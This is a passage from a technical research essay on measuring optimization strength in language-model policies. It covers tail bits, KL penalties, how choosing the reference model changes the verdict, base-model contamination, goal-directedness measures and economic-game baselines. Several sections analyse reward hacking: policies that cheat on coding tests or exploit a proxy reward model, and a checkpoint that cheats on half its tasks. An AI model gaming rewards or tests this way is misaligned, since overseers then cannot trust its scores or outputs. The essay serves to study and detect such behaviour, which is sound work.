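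The first answer is in the top 0.1 per cent by the reward model's score and below the median by the other two. If a policy regularly wrote such answers, ranking them by the reward model would show strong optimization, as much as keeping the best of several hundred draws. Ranking them by the tests would show that the policy does worse than the base model. Both results are correct, and together they suggest that the policy is optimizing for something the reward model measures, such as polish, rather than correctness.

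A policy that regularly wrote the third answer would look unremarkable if judged by the reward model alone, and as good as any other policy if judged by the tests alone. Only the programmer's ranking would reveal the cheating. The fourth answer would get its highest reading from the programmer's ranking, but 200 comparisons can certify only about 6 bits for any answer, so human judges are a poor way to measure very strong optimization.

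### Changes that keep the order

Changing the scores without changing their order, such as by doubling every reward or squaring rewards that are never negative, doesn't affect ranks. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of when best-of-*n* sampling stops helping, points out that any strictly increasing change to the scores also leaves best-of-*n* sampling unchanged. A quantilizer keeps the same top fraction too.

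Policies trained with a KL penalty do change with the choice of score, because the optimal policy weights each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β). Suppose the reference gives three answers equally often and β is 0.5.

| Rewards of the three answers | Probabilities after training | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5% | 0.27 |
| Doubled: 0, 1 and 2 | 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% | 0.66 |
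| Squared: 0, 0.25 and 1 | 10.0%, 16.4% and 73.6% | 0.35 |

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that multiplying the rewards and β by the same factor preserves the optimal policy, so doubling β undoes the effect of doubling the rewards. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that fixing the size of the divergence instead of β also removes the effect of scale. A reader therefore can't judge optimization strength from β without knowing the scale of the reward.

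Squaring changes the gaps between answers' scores in a way that no choice of β can undo. The choice of score matters less when the penalty is weak. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains on functions of an answer's rank, proves that the gap between the optimal policies for different functions shrinks in proportion to β as β goes to zero, when all of them put nearly all their probability on the best answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward ranks all actions as the true reward does, its optimal KL-penalized policy has a higher average true reward than the reference, even when the penalty is strong, unless every action is equally good.

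An order-preserving change can also alter the ranking if the experimenter averages or adds scores afterwards. Suppose one program takes 1 second on half its runs and 9 seconds on the rest, while another always takes 4. The second is faster by average time (4 seconds against 5), but the first is faster by average log time, which corresponds to 3 seconds against 4. Similarly, if a score adds marks for correctness and politeness, doubling the politeness marks can change how it ranks answers.

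### Pass-or-fail scores

Merging several levels of a score into one limits how much optimization the measure can detect. If 30 per cent of the base model's programs pass a set of tests, and the score records only whether a program passes, every passing program has a tail probability of 0.3, or 1.74 bits. No policy can average more than that. The base model itself averages 0.52 bits, so optimization can add at most 1.22 bits.

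Best-of-20 sampling already gets close to that ceiling. It passes 99.9 per cent of the time, so its average is within 0.002 bits of best-of-a-million. Average ranks have a ceiling too, as win rates do. Jacobson and colleagues give tied answers the average of their ranks. Under that rule, every passing answer here is at the 85th percentile, and more sampling can't raise a policy's average above that.

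The ceiling depends on the reference's pass rate for each prompt, so the average pass rate doesn't determine it. If the base model passes half the time on every problem in a set, the ceiling is 1 bit. If, in a second set, it passes 99.9 per cent of the time on half the problems and 0.1 per cent on the others, its average pass rate is still half, but the ceilings average 5 bits. A policy that passes everything would appear to optimize five times as hard on the second set.

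Harder tests raise the maximum optimization that can be measured, and so does a finer score, such as one that ranks passing programs by speed. But a finer score requires guessing more about what the policy optimizes for. If a policy optimized only for correctness, its programs would fall at random places in the speed ranking, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it was mildly optimizing for speed.

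### Scores chosen after the fact

If an experimenter chooses the score after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour can rank first. For the third answer in the table, the experimenter could rank programs by how many stored results they contain. In the extreme case, the score is 1 for the exact text the policy wrote and 0 for every other text. The answer's tail probability is then its probability under the base model, which for a long text corresponds to hundreds of bits.

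Alex Altair's unfinished post *Draft: Detecting optimization* compares this problem to a puzzle about coins. Every sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has the same probability, about one in a million, yet 20 heads in a row would convince most people that the coin is rigged, because they already thought a coin that always lands heads was possible. If they gave that possibility a probability of only one in 10,000, the 20 heads would raise the odds to about 105 to 1 in favour of the rigged coin. A jumbled sequence would be just as certain from a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But there are about a million such coins to consider, so the prior probability of each is too low for the evidence to make up for it.

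By the same reasoning, an experimenter can try many scores, as long as they correct for the search. Suppose they try *k* scores and report the one on which an output ranks highest. The chance that a draw from the reference distribution reaches the top fraction *t* on at least one of the scores is at most *k* × *t*, so subtracting log2 *k* bits from the best reading is enough. An output that gets 10 bits on the best of 64 scores has 4 bits after the correction.

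Altair's post suggests giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. For scores, this would mean subtracting the number of bits needed to write down each score from its result. A short rule such as "faster is better" would lose few bits. A score that picks out one exact text would lose about as many bits as it gains, because writing down the score means writing down the text. The penalty depends on the description language, and no program can find the shortest description in every case. The experimenter can avoid both problems by listing the scores in advance, with weights that add up to 1, and using the negative base-2 logarithm of each score's weight as its penalty.

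Testing the score on fresh prompts removes the need to correct for the number of scores tried. The experimenter chooses the best of a thousand scores on half of the prompts, then measures the policy with that score on the other half. A score that fits only the texts in the first half will give ordinary readings on the second. Altair suggests the stronger test of checking whether the process keeps pursuing the score in other environments.

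Fixing the list of scores beforehand has the opposite weakness. A policy that strongly pursues something absent from the list will get ordinary readings, so such readings rule out strong optimization only for the listed scores. A small KL divergence from the reference distribution can rule it out for the other scores too, because it limits the average tail bits on every score.

### Searching over goals

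Instead of listing scores, a researcher can ask how well any goal of a certain kind predicts the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a measure on this idea. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes that function predicts it well. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness works as follows:

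1. Choose a utility function, and for each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where a larger β means a sharper preference for the best option.
2. Find the β whose policy gives the highest average log-probability to the choices that the system actually makes.
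3. Subtract the average log-probability under a policy that chooses completely at random.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

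Trying every β makes the result independent of the units of utility. Some earlier methods fixed β, so doubling the utility of cheese made the same mouse look more goal-directed. The measure still depends on the sizes of the utilities, so, unlike tail bits, it can change when the utilities are squared. It also gives the same score, 0.69, to a mouse that always avoids the cheese and one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by the sign of the gain would fix this.

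The random policy is the reference here. Using a base model instead would turn the candidate predictions into the ideal KL-penalized policies. For a single choice, the measure would then equal the smallest KL from the base model among all policies with the same average utility as the trained policy. If a base model passes a test 30 per cent of the time and a trained policy passes it 90 per cent of the time, the result is 0.79 nats, regardless of other changes in the policy's style.

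When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest value over a class of utility functions. The after-the-fact problem returns if that class contains functions of the system's own actions, because any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation can then get the maximum score. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. Instead, a researcher picks target variables outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The class is then small enough for the measure to be informative, since a mouse can only prefer having the cheese, prefer not having it or be indifferent.

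One experiment shows how much the measure depends on the class of utility functions considered. In a small grid world, optimal policies were trained for goal regions of different sizes. Measured against the true reward, goal-directedness fell as the region grew, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a policy is aiming for it. When the measure instead used a neural network that could represent any utility function over positions, goal-directedness stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so they looked like strong optimizers of a narrower goal than the one they were trained on.

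Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like this one that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that a goal can always be made more specific. A tennis player who wins easily may have wanted to win, or to win by a wide margin, and the behaviour fits both. The objection also applies to tail bits, since the same match might be in the top half of results by who won and in the top 1 per cent by margin. Neither figure is arbitrary, because each is a fact about a stated score and reference, but the objection does undermine any claim to have found the one score the player was pursuing.

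Other recent work supports that limit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, calls the problem ill-posed because many rewards produce the same behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this measure can show that behaviour is consistent with maximizing some objective, but not that the objective is the agent's own.

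Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoided the search by giving the model its goal in the prompt. They measured how much of its ability a model uses by dividing its gain over random choice by the gain it would make if it used its abilities fully. For example, if random choices build a 15 cm tower, the model builds a 17 cm tower, and full use of its abilities would build an 18 cm tower, the measure is 2/3. To estimate what full use would achieve, they separately tested the necessary skills, such as measuring a block from noisy readings, and simulated how well a model with those skills could do.

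Of eight models tested in March and April 2025, most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured each block too few times. A weak model can score 1 for goal-directedness by doing its best and still rank low among better models' answers. Tail bits reflect both ability and effort, so a policy that appears mild may be holding back or may be unable to do better.

Examining a system's internals is another way to narrow down its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's moves in a grid world with the optimal ones and examined its internal activations. The activations contained a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence that the model was heading for the goal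 than its moves alone, but the experimenters had chosen the goal, so they knew what to look for.

### When the two ranks move apart

An answer that ranks high on a proxy score normally ranks lower on the intended score, so a lower rank is not by itself a sign of over-optimization. If the two scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, an answer three standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to be only 1.5 above average on the intended score. That is 3.9 bits instead of 9.5, and the imperfect proxy alone explains the difference. If a policy's answers fall below the reference average on the intended score, that needs another explanation.

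A fall in the intended score doesn't have to come from strong optimization. *Whether or Where?* shows that, for a continuous proxy score and a given *n*, the average intended score of best-of-*n* answers depends only on the average intended score of reference answers at each proxy percentile. Suppose the intended score equals the proxy percentile, as a fraction, up to the 99th, and is zero above that because the highest-scoring answers are all exploits. The base model then averages 0.49, best-of-10 averages 0.81 and best-of-100 averages 0.36. If the exploits filled the top 20 per cent instead, the base model would average 0.32 and best-of-3 would already be slightly worse, at 0.31. Best-of-3 is very mild optimization, so this fall shows that the proxy is bad near the top. How strongly the policy optimized is measured by the proxy rank of its answers.

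Rare exploits are better evidence of strong optimization. As Wahi notes, an exploit's probability under the base model and the number of draws limit how often best-of-*n* can find it. A policy that uses a one-in-a-million exploit on most attempts must therefore have moved much further from the base model than best-of-100 does.

Other causes could produce the same pattern without any search for a high proxy score. A developer might tune a model on long, polished examples that contain errors, and the model would copy both the style and the errors. Training on a narrow set of tasks might damage a model's accuracy but leave its polish intact. A researcher who reads only the transcripts with the highest proxy scores will also find many whose intended scores are much lower.

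An experimenter can find the policy's equivalent *n* on the proxy score, then compare the policy's rank on the intended score with that of best-of-*n*. If the ranks are about equal, selection from the base model's answers is enough to explain the policy's fall in rank on the intended score. If the policy ranks much lower, it may have found exploits that the base model almost never produces, or it may have lost abilities. A control model trained on the same tasks without the proxy reward would help distinguish these two cases.

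This comparison needs both scores for the same outputs. Three studies from 2026 have collected both, but they report the intended score as an average, not a rank. *Whether or Where?* ranks answers within each prompt by proxy score and records whether each is correct. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) sorts 256 answers per prompt by proxy reward and looks up each answer's "gold" reward, its stand-in for true preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses 8,192 answers per prompt to compare the gains in proxy and gold reward under best-of-*n*, with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 noisy or noiseless comparisons.

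Sorting the same answers a second time, by gold reward, would give each answer's rank under both scores. The estimates could reach about 8 bits with 256 answers and 13 with 8,192. Converting the published gains into ranks would be less reliable, because those gains are in standard deviations and the conversion assumes a bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* plots the gold scores of four prompts against a bell curve and finds that they deviate from it, particularly in the tails.

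## How the choice of reference changes the verdict

Even with the score fixed, the same answer can look extreme or ordinary depending on the reference. The reference can be a group of people facing the same decision. For a language model, the usual references are earlier versions of the same model, and the distance from each one measures the effect of a different stretch of training.

| Reference | What a distance from it measures |
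|---|---|
| Uniformly random text | All of training, including learning to write |
| Base model | All post-training |
| Base model with a prompt | The part of post-training that a prompt can't replace |
| Instruct model | Reward training, if it started from that model |
| Earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Training since that checkpoint |

Suppose a policy writes an answer that the base model matches or beats once in 1,000 tries, the instruct model once in 10, and the last checkpoint once in 2. The answer gets 10 tail bits against the base model, 3.3 against the instruct model and 1 against the checkpoint. A reader who saw only the base model score would suspect strong optimization, even though the answer is unremarkable for the checkpoint, whose own answers average 1.44 bits against it.

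All three readings are correct, and for a single answer they are consistent with each other. Instruction tuning made answers this good 100 times as common, which accounts for 6.6 bits. Reward training up to the checkpoint made them another five times as common, which accounts for 2.3 bits. The remaining bit comes from the answer's rank among the checkpoint's own outputs.

Random text is a poor reference for long outputs. A policy's KL from uniformly random text is the logarithm of the number of possible texts minus the policy's entropy, which is the average of −ln of the probability it gives its own outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, the logarithm is 5,756 nats. If the base model's entropy is 1 nat per token and the policy's is 0.3, their distances from random text are 5,256 and 5,606 nats, so most of each distance reflects the ability to write, which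 both models share. A random reference works better when there are few options, as with MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which could only go left or right.

### Where the base model ends

Even "the base model" can mean different things. Many developers now follow the main pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on denser material such as mathematics, code and example instructions. The released base model of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has already been through midtraining. For IBM's Granite 3.3, researchers added midtraining to a released base model themselves.

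The table gives scores at three points for both model families. The OLMo 2 figures come from *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on how-to procedures. The Granite figures are for the competition problems in MATH500 and come from IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*.

| Model and test | Before midtraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
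| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters, how-to procedures | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters, how-to procedures | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion parameters, MATH500 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |

After post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 scored slightly worse than its released base model but nearly four times as high as it had at the end of pretraining. For Granite, the pass rates alone imply a KL of at least 0.94 nats between the final model and the model before midtraining, but the lower bound between the final model and the midtrained one is only 0.005 nats. The midtrained Granite also wrote longer answers, averaging 2,254 tokens against 120.

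Midtraining can use far fewer tokens than pretraining. *PRISM*, a study of Granite, Llama and Mistral base models, found that about 27 billion tokens of midtraining were enough to affect reasoning. Pretraining runs now use trillions. Before using a "base" model, an experimenter therefore has to find out which training stages it has been through.

### When the base model misses the format

In the worked example, the base model might match the policy's answer only once in 1,000 tries because 99 of every 100 outputs continue the prompt with more questions instead of attempting an answer. If one in ten of the real attempts is as good as the policy's answer, about 6.6 of the 10 bits come from following the format and 3.3 from quality. The instruct model always attempts an answer and also matches the policy's one time in ten, so instruction tuning improved only the format.

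An experimenter can test how much of the reading comes from format by ranking the answer only among the base model's real attempts, or by giving the base model a prompt with a few worked examples. If the reading falls from 10 bits to about 3.3, most of the base figure came from format. If it stays near 10, the base model rarely writes an answer this good, even among its real attempts. The filtered sample may overstate the base model's usual ability, though, because text in the right format may come from the better sources in the training data.

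*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that forced each answer to begin with a short cue, such as "To determine", on two Olmo 3 and two Qwen3 models. All four models started with higher accuracy on MATH500 when they had the cue. For Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning then added little to what the cued base model could already do, so most of the apparent gain in skill over the plain base model disappears when the cued model is the reference.

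The KL between the trained and base models was also largest at the start of an answer and dropped sharply afterward. In Qwen3-4B, training raised the probability of starting with "To" from 0.20 to 0.58, which implies a KL of at least 0.35 nats at that position. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that fixing a prompt template can improve a model more than reinforcement learning.

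### A harmless reference and a neutral one

Taylor's guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the reference's expected harm, so it needs a reference whose choices do little harm. That reference may already pursue the goal skilfully. To measure optimization strength, we instead need a reference that doesn't already pursue the goal, though it may sometimes do damage.

Careful professional programmers would make a good reference for the guarantee, because they almost never delete a user's files. But they also try to write fast programs, so they would be a poor reference for measuring how hard a policy pursues speed. Measured against them, a policy that optimized as hard as they do would average 1.44 bits. Programs sampled from a base model would be a more neutral reference for speed, but more of them may be harmful.

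A reference is neutral or trusted only in certain respects. For example, it can be neutral about speed but biased towards politeness. When Cohen and colleagues call a policy "trusted", they mean only that it avoids the bad outcomes the designers are worried about.

A recent checkpoint can be a poor reference both for measuring optimization and for bounding bad behavior. Suppose the checkpoint already cheats on half its coding tasks and the next version cheats on 60 per cent. Grouping outputs by whether they cheat gives a KL of 0.02 nats, which looks mild, and a guarantee relative to the checkpoint would permit cheating on every task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the reference for the KL penalty is usually the instruct model but can be a previous reinforcement learning checkpoint.

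Updating the reference after each round of training can hide a large total change. Suppose each of ten rounds produces a 0.5-quantilizer of the previous model, always using the same score. Each new model averages 2.4 bits against its predecessor, but the last model is a 1/1,024-quantilizer of the original and averages 11.4 bits against it.

An experimenter can use two references, checking the density ratios against one known to be harmless and calculating tail bits against one that is neutral with respect to the score.

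### Is the default distribution the whole problem?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert, and thought that choosing the default distribution was the entire problem. Saying that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert requires already knowing what makes a task hard, which the measure was supposed to determine. The commenter also objected that a baseline consists of events that didn't happen, so it exists in someone's mind, whereas optimization seems to happen in the world.

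Another reader replied that a measure with no explicit baseline still has a hidden one. For example, a list of outcomes might have one entry for "the laws of physics continue to hold" and about a billion for ways of breaking them. A measure that simply counts entries would then give about 30 bits to anything that leaves physics intact, including a rock. Counting entries amounts to choosing a uniform reference, which makes sense only if the outcomes are equally possible. The reader advised keeping careful track of which baseline a measurement uses.

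To avoid baselines, one commenter suggested that a system might count as optimized when its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces its state, falls. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about either. But this measure ignores how outcomes are ranked. A file full of zeros is much simpler than a working program, and a coding model that produced the zeros would not be optimizing well.

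The objection that a baseline exists only in the observer's mind has little force for language models, because their references are programs. Anyone with the weights can run the base model 10,000 times and count how often it matches an answer, and the count doesn't depend on what the experimenter believes. But it still depends on which model the experimenter ran, and no fact about the policy determines the right one. "This model optimizes mildly" is therefore incomplete without a reference. A developer who wants a low reading can also pick the latest checkpoint as the reference. Choosing the references before measuring, and reporting results for at least two, makes this harder.

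### Distances along a chain of models

A developer can't get the total distance from the base model by adding up the KL divergences measured at each stage of training, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

Suppose a model either takes some harmful action or doesn't, and the probability of the harmful action rises at each stage.

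| Model | Probability of the harmful action | KL from the previous model | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 in a million | – | – |
| Instruct model | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Final policy | 10% | 0.14 | 1.06 |

The KLs of the two stages add up to about 0.23 nats, but the final policy's KL from the base model is 1.06 nats. Instruction tuning made the harmful action 10,000 times as likely. The instruct model takes that action only 1 per cent of the time, so the logarithm of that ratio has a weight of 1 per cent in its KL from the base model. The final policy takes the action 10 per cent of the time, so the same logarithm has ten times the weight in its KL from the base model.

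The gap can even be infinite. If an imitator sometimes does something that the people it imitates never would, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the people. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how small the people's KL from the imitator is. Training can usually make that KL small, but safety depends on the policy's KL from the people.

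The sum can also be too large. If reward training exactly undid instruction tuning, each stage would have a positive KL, but the final policy would have zero KL from the base model.

The maximum density ratio is easier to combine across stages. If the first stage makes no action more than 10,000 times as likely, and the next makes none more than 10 times as likely, then no action becomes more than 100,000 times as likely overall. Multiplying the caps for each stage therefore gives a valid, though sometimes loose, cap for the whole chain.

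### How neutral base models still are

The case for a base model as a neutral reference assumes that it has only learned to predict what people write, which is true of few base models from 2025 and 2026. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a 400-billion-parameter open model, notes that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. In a talk called *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), Arcee's head of pretraining, describes the base model as changing from a general starting point for human knowledge into preparation for reasoning and acting as an agent. He estimates that web text made up about 85 per cent of the training mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and makes up about 15 per cent for a recent Microsoft model.

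NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining included synthetic examples in the style of instruction tuning and questions that NVIDIA generated using the training portions of public benchmarks as seeds. In a test on a related model, adding the benchmark-style data to a further pretraining run of 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Using a model trained on such data as the reference would make high scores on the benchmark look less unusual.

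Such data also spreads between laboratories, so a base model from one laboratory can pick up the habits of another's tuned models. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, was trained on an NVIDIA dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had largely written. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to annotate pretraining documents with reflections that cite a charter of values. Even an early checkpoint of a model trained this way would not be neutral about those values.

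Contamination can limit the optimization we measure. Suppose 1 per cent of a base model's answers imitate a tuned assistant, and half of those are as good as the policy's answer. The tail probability is then at least 0.005, so the measured optimization can't exceed about 7.6 bits, even if all the base model's other answers are far worse. If that 1 per cent copied the policy's own distribution, the KL divergence of the policy from the base model couldn't exceed about 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on imitative references uses the same kind of argument.

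Base models can already lean towards a tuned model's behaviour. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 90 per cent for chat models. If responses are scored by whether they refuse, a chat model's refusal counts as only about 1.1 bits of optimization against those base models. One possible cause is text written by ChatGPT in the pretraining data. A commenter on the post suggested another, that developers now filter harmful material out of pretraining data. Filtering may make a base model a safer reference for a guarantee but a less neutral one for measuring how strongly a policy pursues refusal.

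Some developers have tried to keep synthetic data out of a base model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, with no text generated by language models for pretraining and an effort to remove AI-written text from the collected sources. ByteDance's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) offers two base models, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without, because such data may affect research on post-training. The model trained with synthetic data scores higher on most benchmarks. A researcher can use each model in turn as the reference to measure how much the synthetic data changes the result.

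Arcee released a checkpoint called TrueBase, taken after 10 trillion of the model's 17 trillion pretraining tokens. It was trained on no instruction data, but its training data probably still included machine-written text, because the full dataset contained over 8 trillion synthetic tokens and only 7 trillion tokens of training came after the checkpoint.

### Which base models are available

| Model | Published versions | Instruction-like data before post-training |
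|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Base model, tuned models, every intermediate checkpoint | In midtraining |
| Trinity Large, 400 billion | Final base model, TrueBase, a lightly tuned model | None in TrueBase |
| Seed-OSS, 36 billion | Two base models, an instruct model | In one base model only |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | Base model, post-trained model | In pretraining |
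| Qwen3, 32 billion | Tuned model only | No base model to examine |
| Phi-4 | Tuned model only | No base model to examine |

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the missing Phi-4 base model to its developer's safety concerns. Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other families whose developers publish both data and weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compares its own base model with two other public ones, Ling-flash-Base-2.0 and GLM-4.5-Air-Base.

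Published checkpoints let outsiders choose a reference from before midtraining. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints from the untrained network, from about 8 billion, 50 billion, 500 billion, 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens, and from the end of the main pretraining stage. Very early checkpoints, though, produce text little better than random. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured the KL between checkpoints of Pythia, an open family of models. During the first 1,430 training steps, this KL mostly exceeded 10 bits per byte of text.

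### Without a published base model

When a laboratory sells access to a model but doesn't publish the base version, outsiders can use an older release from the same laboratory as the reference. They can sample answers from the older release and rank the new model's answers among them. This measures only what changed between the releases, so it misses any optimization that both share.

Computing KL exactly requires both models' probabilities for each text, which laboratories may not provide. Outsiders can still calculate a lower bound by sorting outputs into groups and comparing how often each model's outputs fall into each group. If the old release cheats on 5 per cent of tasks and the new one on 30 per cent, the KL of the new release relative to the old is at least 0.32 nats.

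A different laboratory's base model can replace the missing one, but it will differ from the policy in much besides post-training. In the Pythia measurements, a difference in model size caused a larger divergence than 1,000 steps of training did. If the substitute is less capable than the policy, the policy's answers will rank high among the substitute's outputs even if the policy optimizes only mildly.

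Using an older base model as the substitute reference avoids some contamination from other models' outputs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean and notes that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on such outputs. But an old, weak model widens the gap in ability between the reference and the policy.

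With several substitutes, an experimenter can at least report a range. If an answer gets between 9 and 12 bits against four unrelated base models of similar ability, the result probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one model. A laboratory could also help without releasing weights by running its private base model on prompts and scores from outsiders and publishing the resulting ranks.

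### Temperature, truncation and prompts

How an experimenter samples from a model also changes the reference. Suppose a base model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.09 nats at that token, which would come to 46 nats over 500 such tokens, even though the model has had no further training.

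This effect is hard to tell apart from that of training because both change next-token probabilities mainly at the same positions. Temperature changes little where the base model is nearly certain of the next token. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with reward training on AIME problems and found that reward training also changed the probabilities most where the base model was unsure. The base model's confidence alone could identify the 10 per cent of positions with the largest KL, at best ranking one of them above one of the remaining positions 98 per cent of the time.

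Temperature affects tail bits by changing how good the reference is. At the pass rates that Karan and Du found on MATH500, a correct answer would get 1.0 bits against the base model with ordinary sampling and 0.5 against the same model at low temperature.

Truncated sampling can distort the comparison. In top-*p* sampling, the model keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of *p*. With *p* set to 0.9, the base model above would drop its third token. If the policy could still produce that token, its KL from the truncated reference would be infinite. Truncating only the policy causes a smaller distortion of at most 0.11 nats per token, but this could still add up to 53 nats over 500 tokens. The simplest course is to leave the reference untruncated at a temperature of 1 and sample the policy with the settings people actually use.

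Prompts can matter even more. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compared how OLMo 2's base model and its versions after instruction tuning and after preference training described themselves. Without the chat template (the markers that show whose turn it is to speak), the tuned models returned most of the way to the base model's behaviour. Removing the template had a larger effect than any of Šekrst's rewordings of the questions. An experimenter who gave every model plain text would therefore find a much smaller distance between the tuned and base models than one who used the template. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may keep more of their tuned behaviour without the template.

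A prompt for the reference should set the format without setting the goal. Two examples, each a question followed by a program, show a base model what to produce. If the prompt asks for the fastest possible program, the base model will favor faster programs too, and the policy's reading will fall. That reading is still meaningful, but it measures how much more strongly the policy optimizes for speed than a base model given the same instruction.

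## Comparing language models with human choices in economic games

Economists have for decades recorded people's choices in simple games with money at stake. These records provide a human reference distribution for language models, and the payoff is a natural score. An experimenter gives a model the same instructions that people received and calculates what its choice earns. The tail probability is the share of people whose choices earn at least as much.

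Five games come up most often:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money, often $100, and the other player has to accept the division.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.
- In the trust game, an investor sends some of a sum to a banker. The amount sent triples, and the banker decides how much of it to return.
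- In the public-goods game, each of four players puts some money into a common pot, and each then receives half of the pot's total. Every dollar contributed costs the giver 50 cents and brings the other three players 50 cents each.
- In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

### Keeping everything

In the dictator game, a player earns the most by keeping everything. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments found that 64 per cent of people gave something, 36 per cent kept everything, and the average gift was 28 per cent of the money. A policy that keeps everything has a tail probability of 0.36, or 1.5 bits, the highest possible score in this game. A system that would do anything for money would therefore get the same score as a student who keeps the money without much thought.

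The average person already scores up to 0.9 bits. The low maximum score hides differences in optimization strength, because a 0.36-quantilizer of human choices and a payoff maximizer both keep everything, so they score the same.

In this game, a single even split is strong evidence against payoff maximizing, because a maximizer that understood the rules would never give half. A single selfish choice is weaker evidence for it, because a maximizer is only 2.8 times as likely to make that choice as a person picked at random.

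Adding more games helps less because some people are consistently selfish. If one person in ten keeps everything in all of twenty dictator-like games, the total payoff of a policy that does the same has a tail probability of at least 0.1, so its reading can't exceed 3.3 bits. If people instead chose independently in each game, only about one in a billion would keep everything every time, and the policy would get 29 bits.

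The ceiling also depends on the rules. Some versions let the dictator take money from the other player, so giving nothing is no longer the most profitable choice. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found his results robust, except that the option to take had a significant effect, which Engel had not found.

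### Equilibrium play and profitable play

The guessing game has the opposite fault, because a choice can be very rare among people without being profitable. Nobody's guess can exceed 100, so two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67. If everyone works that out, nobody guesses above 67, and two-thirds of the average can't exceed 44. Repeating the argument leads to zero, the game's equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chooses it, nobody can gain by choosing differently.

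In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 4.2 per cent of people chose zero in a three-player version of the game when their opponents were human. If choices are ranked by closeness to the equilibrium, a model that chooses zero scores 4.6 bits, three times the maximum in the dictator game. The percentage appears to correspond to 3 people out of 72, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 7 bits.

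But guessing zero usually loses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that people typically guess about 37 in the first round. In a large group, the target, two-thirds of the average guess, would then be near 25, and every guess from 1 to 49 would beat zero. In a three-player game where the other two players guess 25 and 40, a guess of zero makes the target 14.4, so the player who guessed 25 wins. A guess of 15 makes the target 17.8 and wins.

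The experimenter has to score what a choice earns against real opponents. The most direct way is to enter the model's number into games that people have already played. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does this with recorded games from MobLab, an online platform where teachers run economics experiments.

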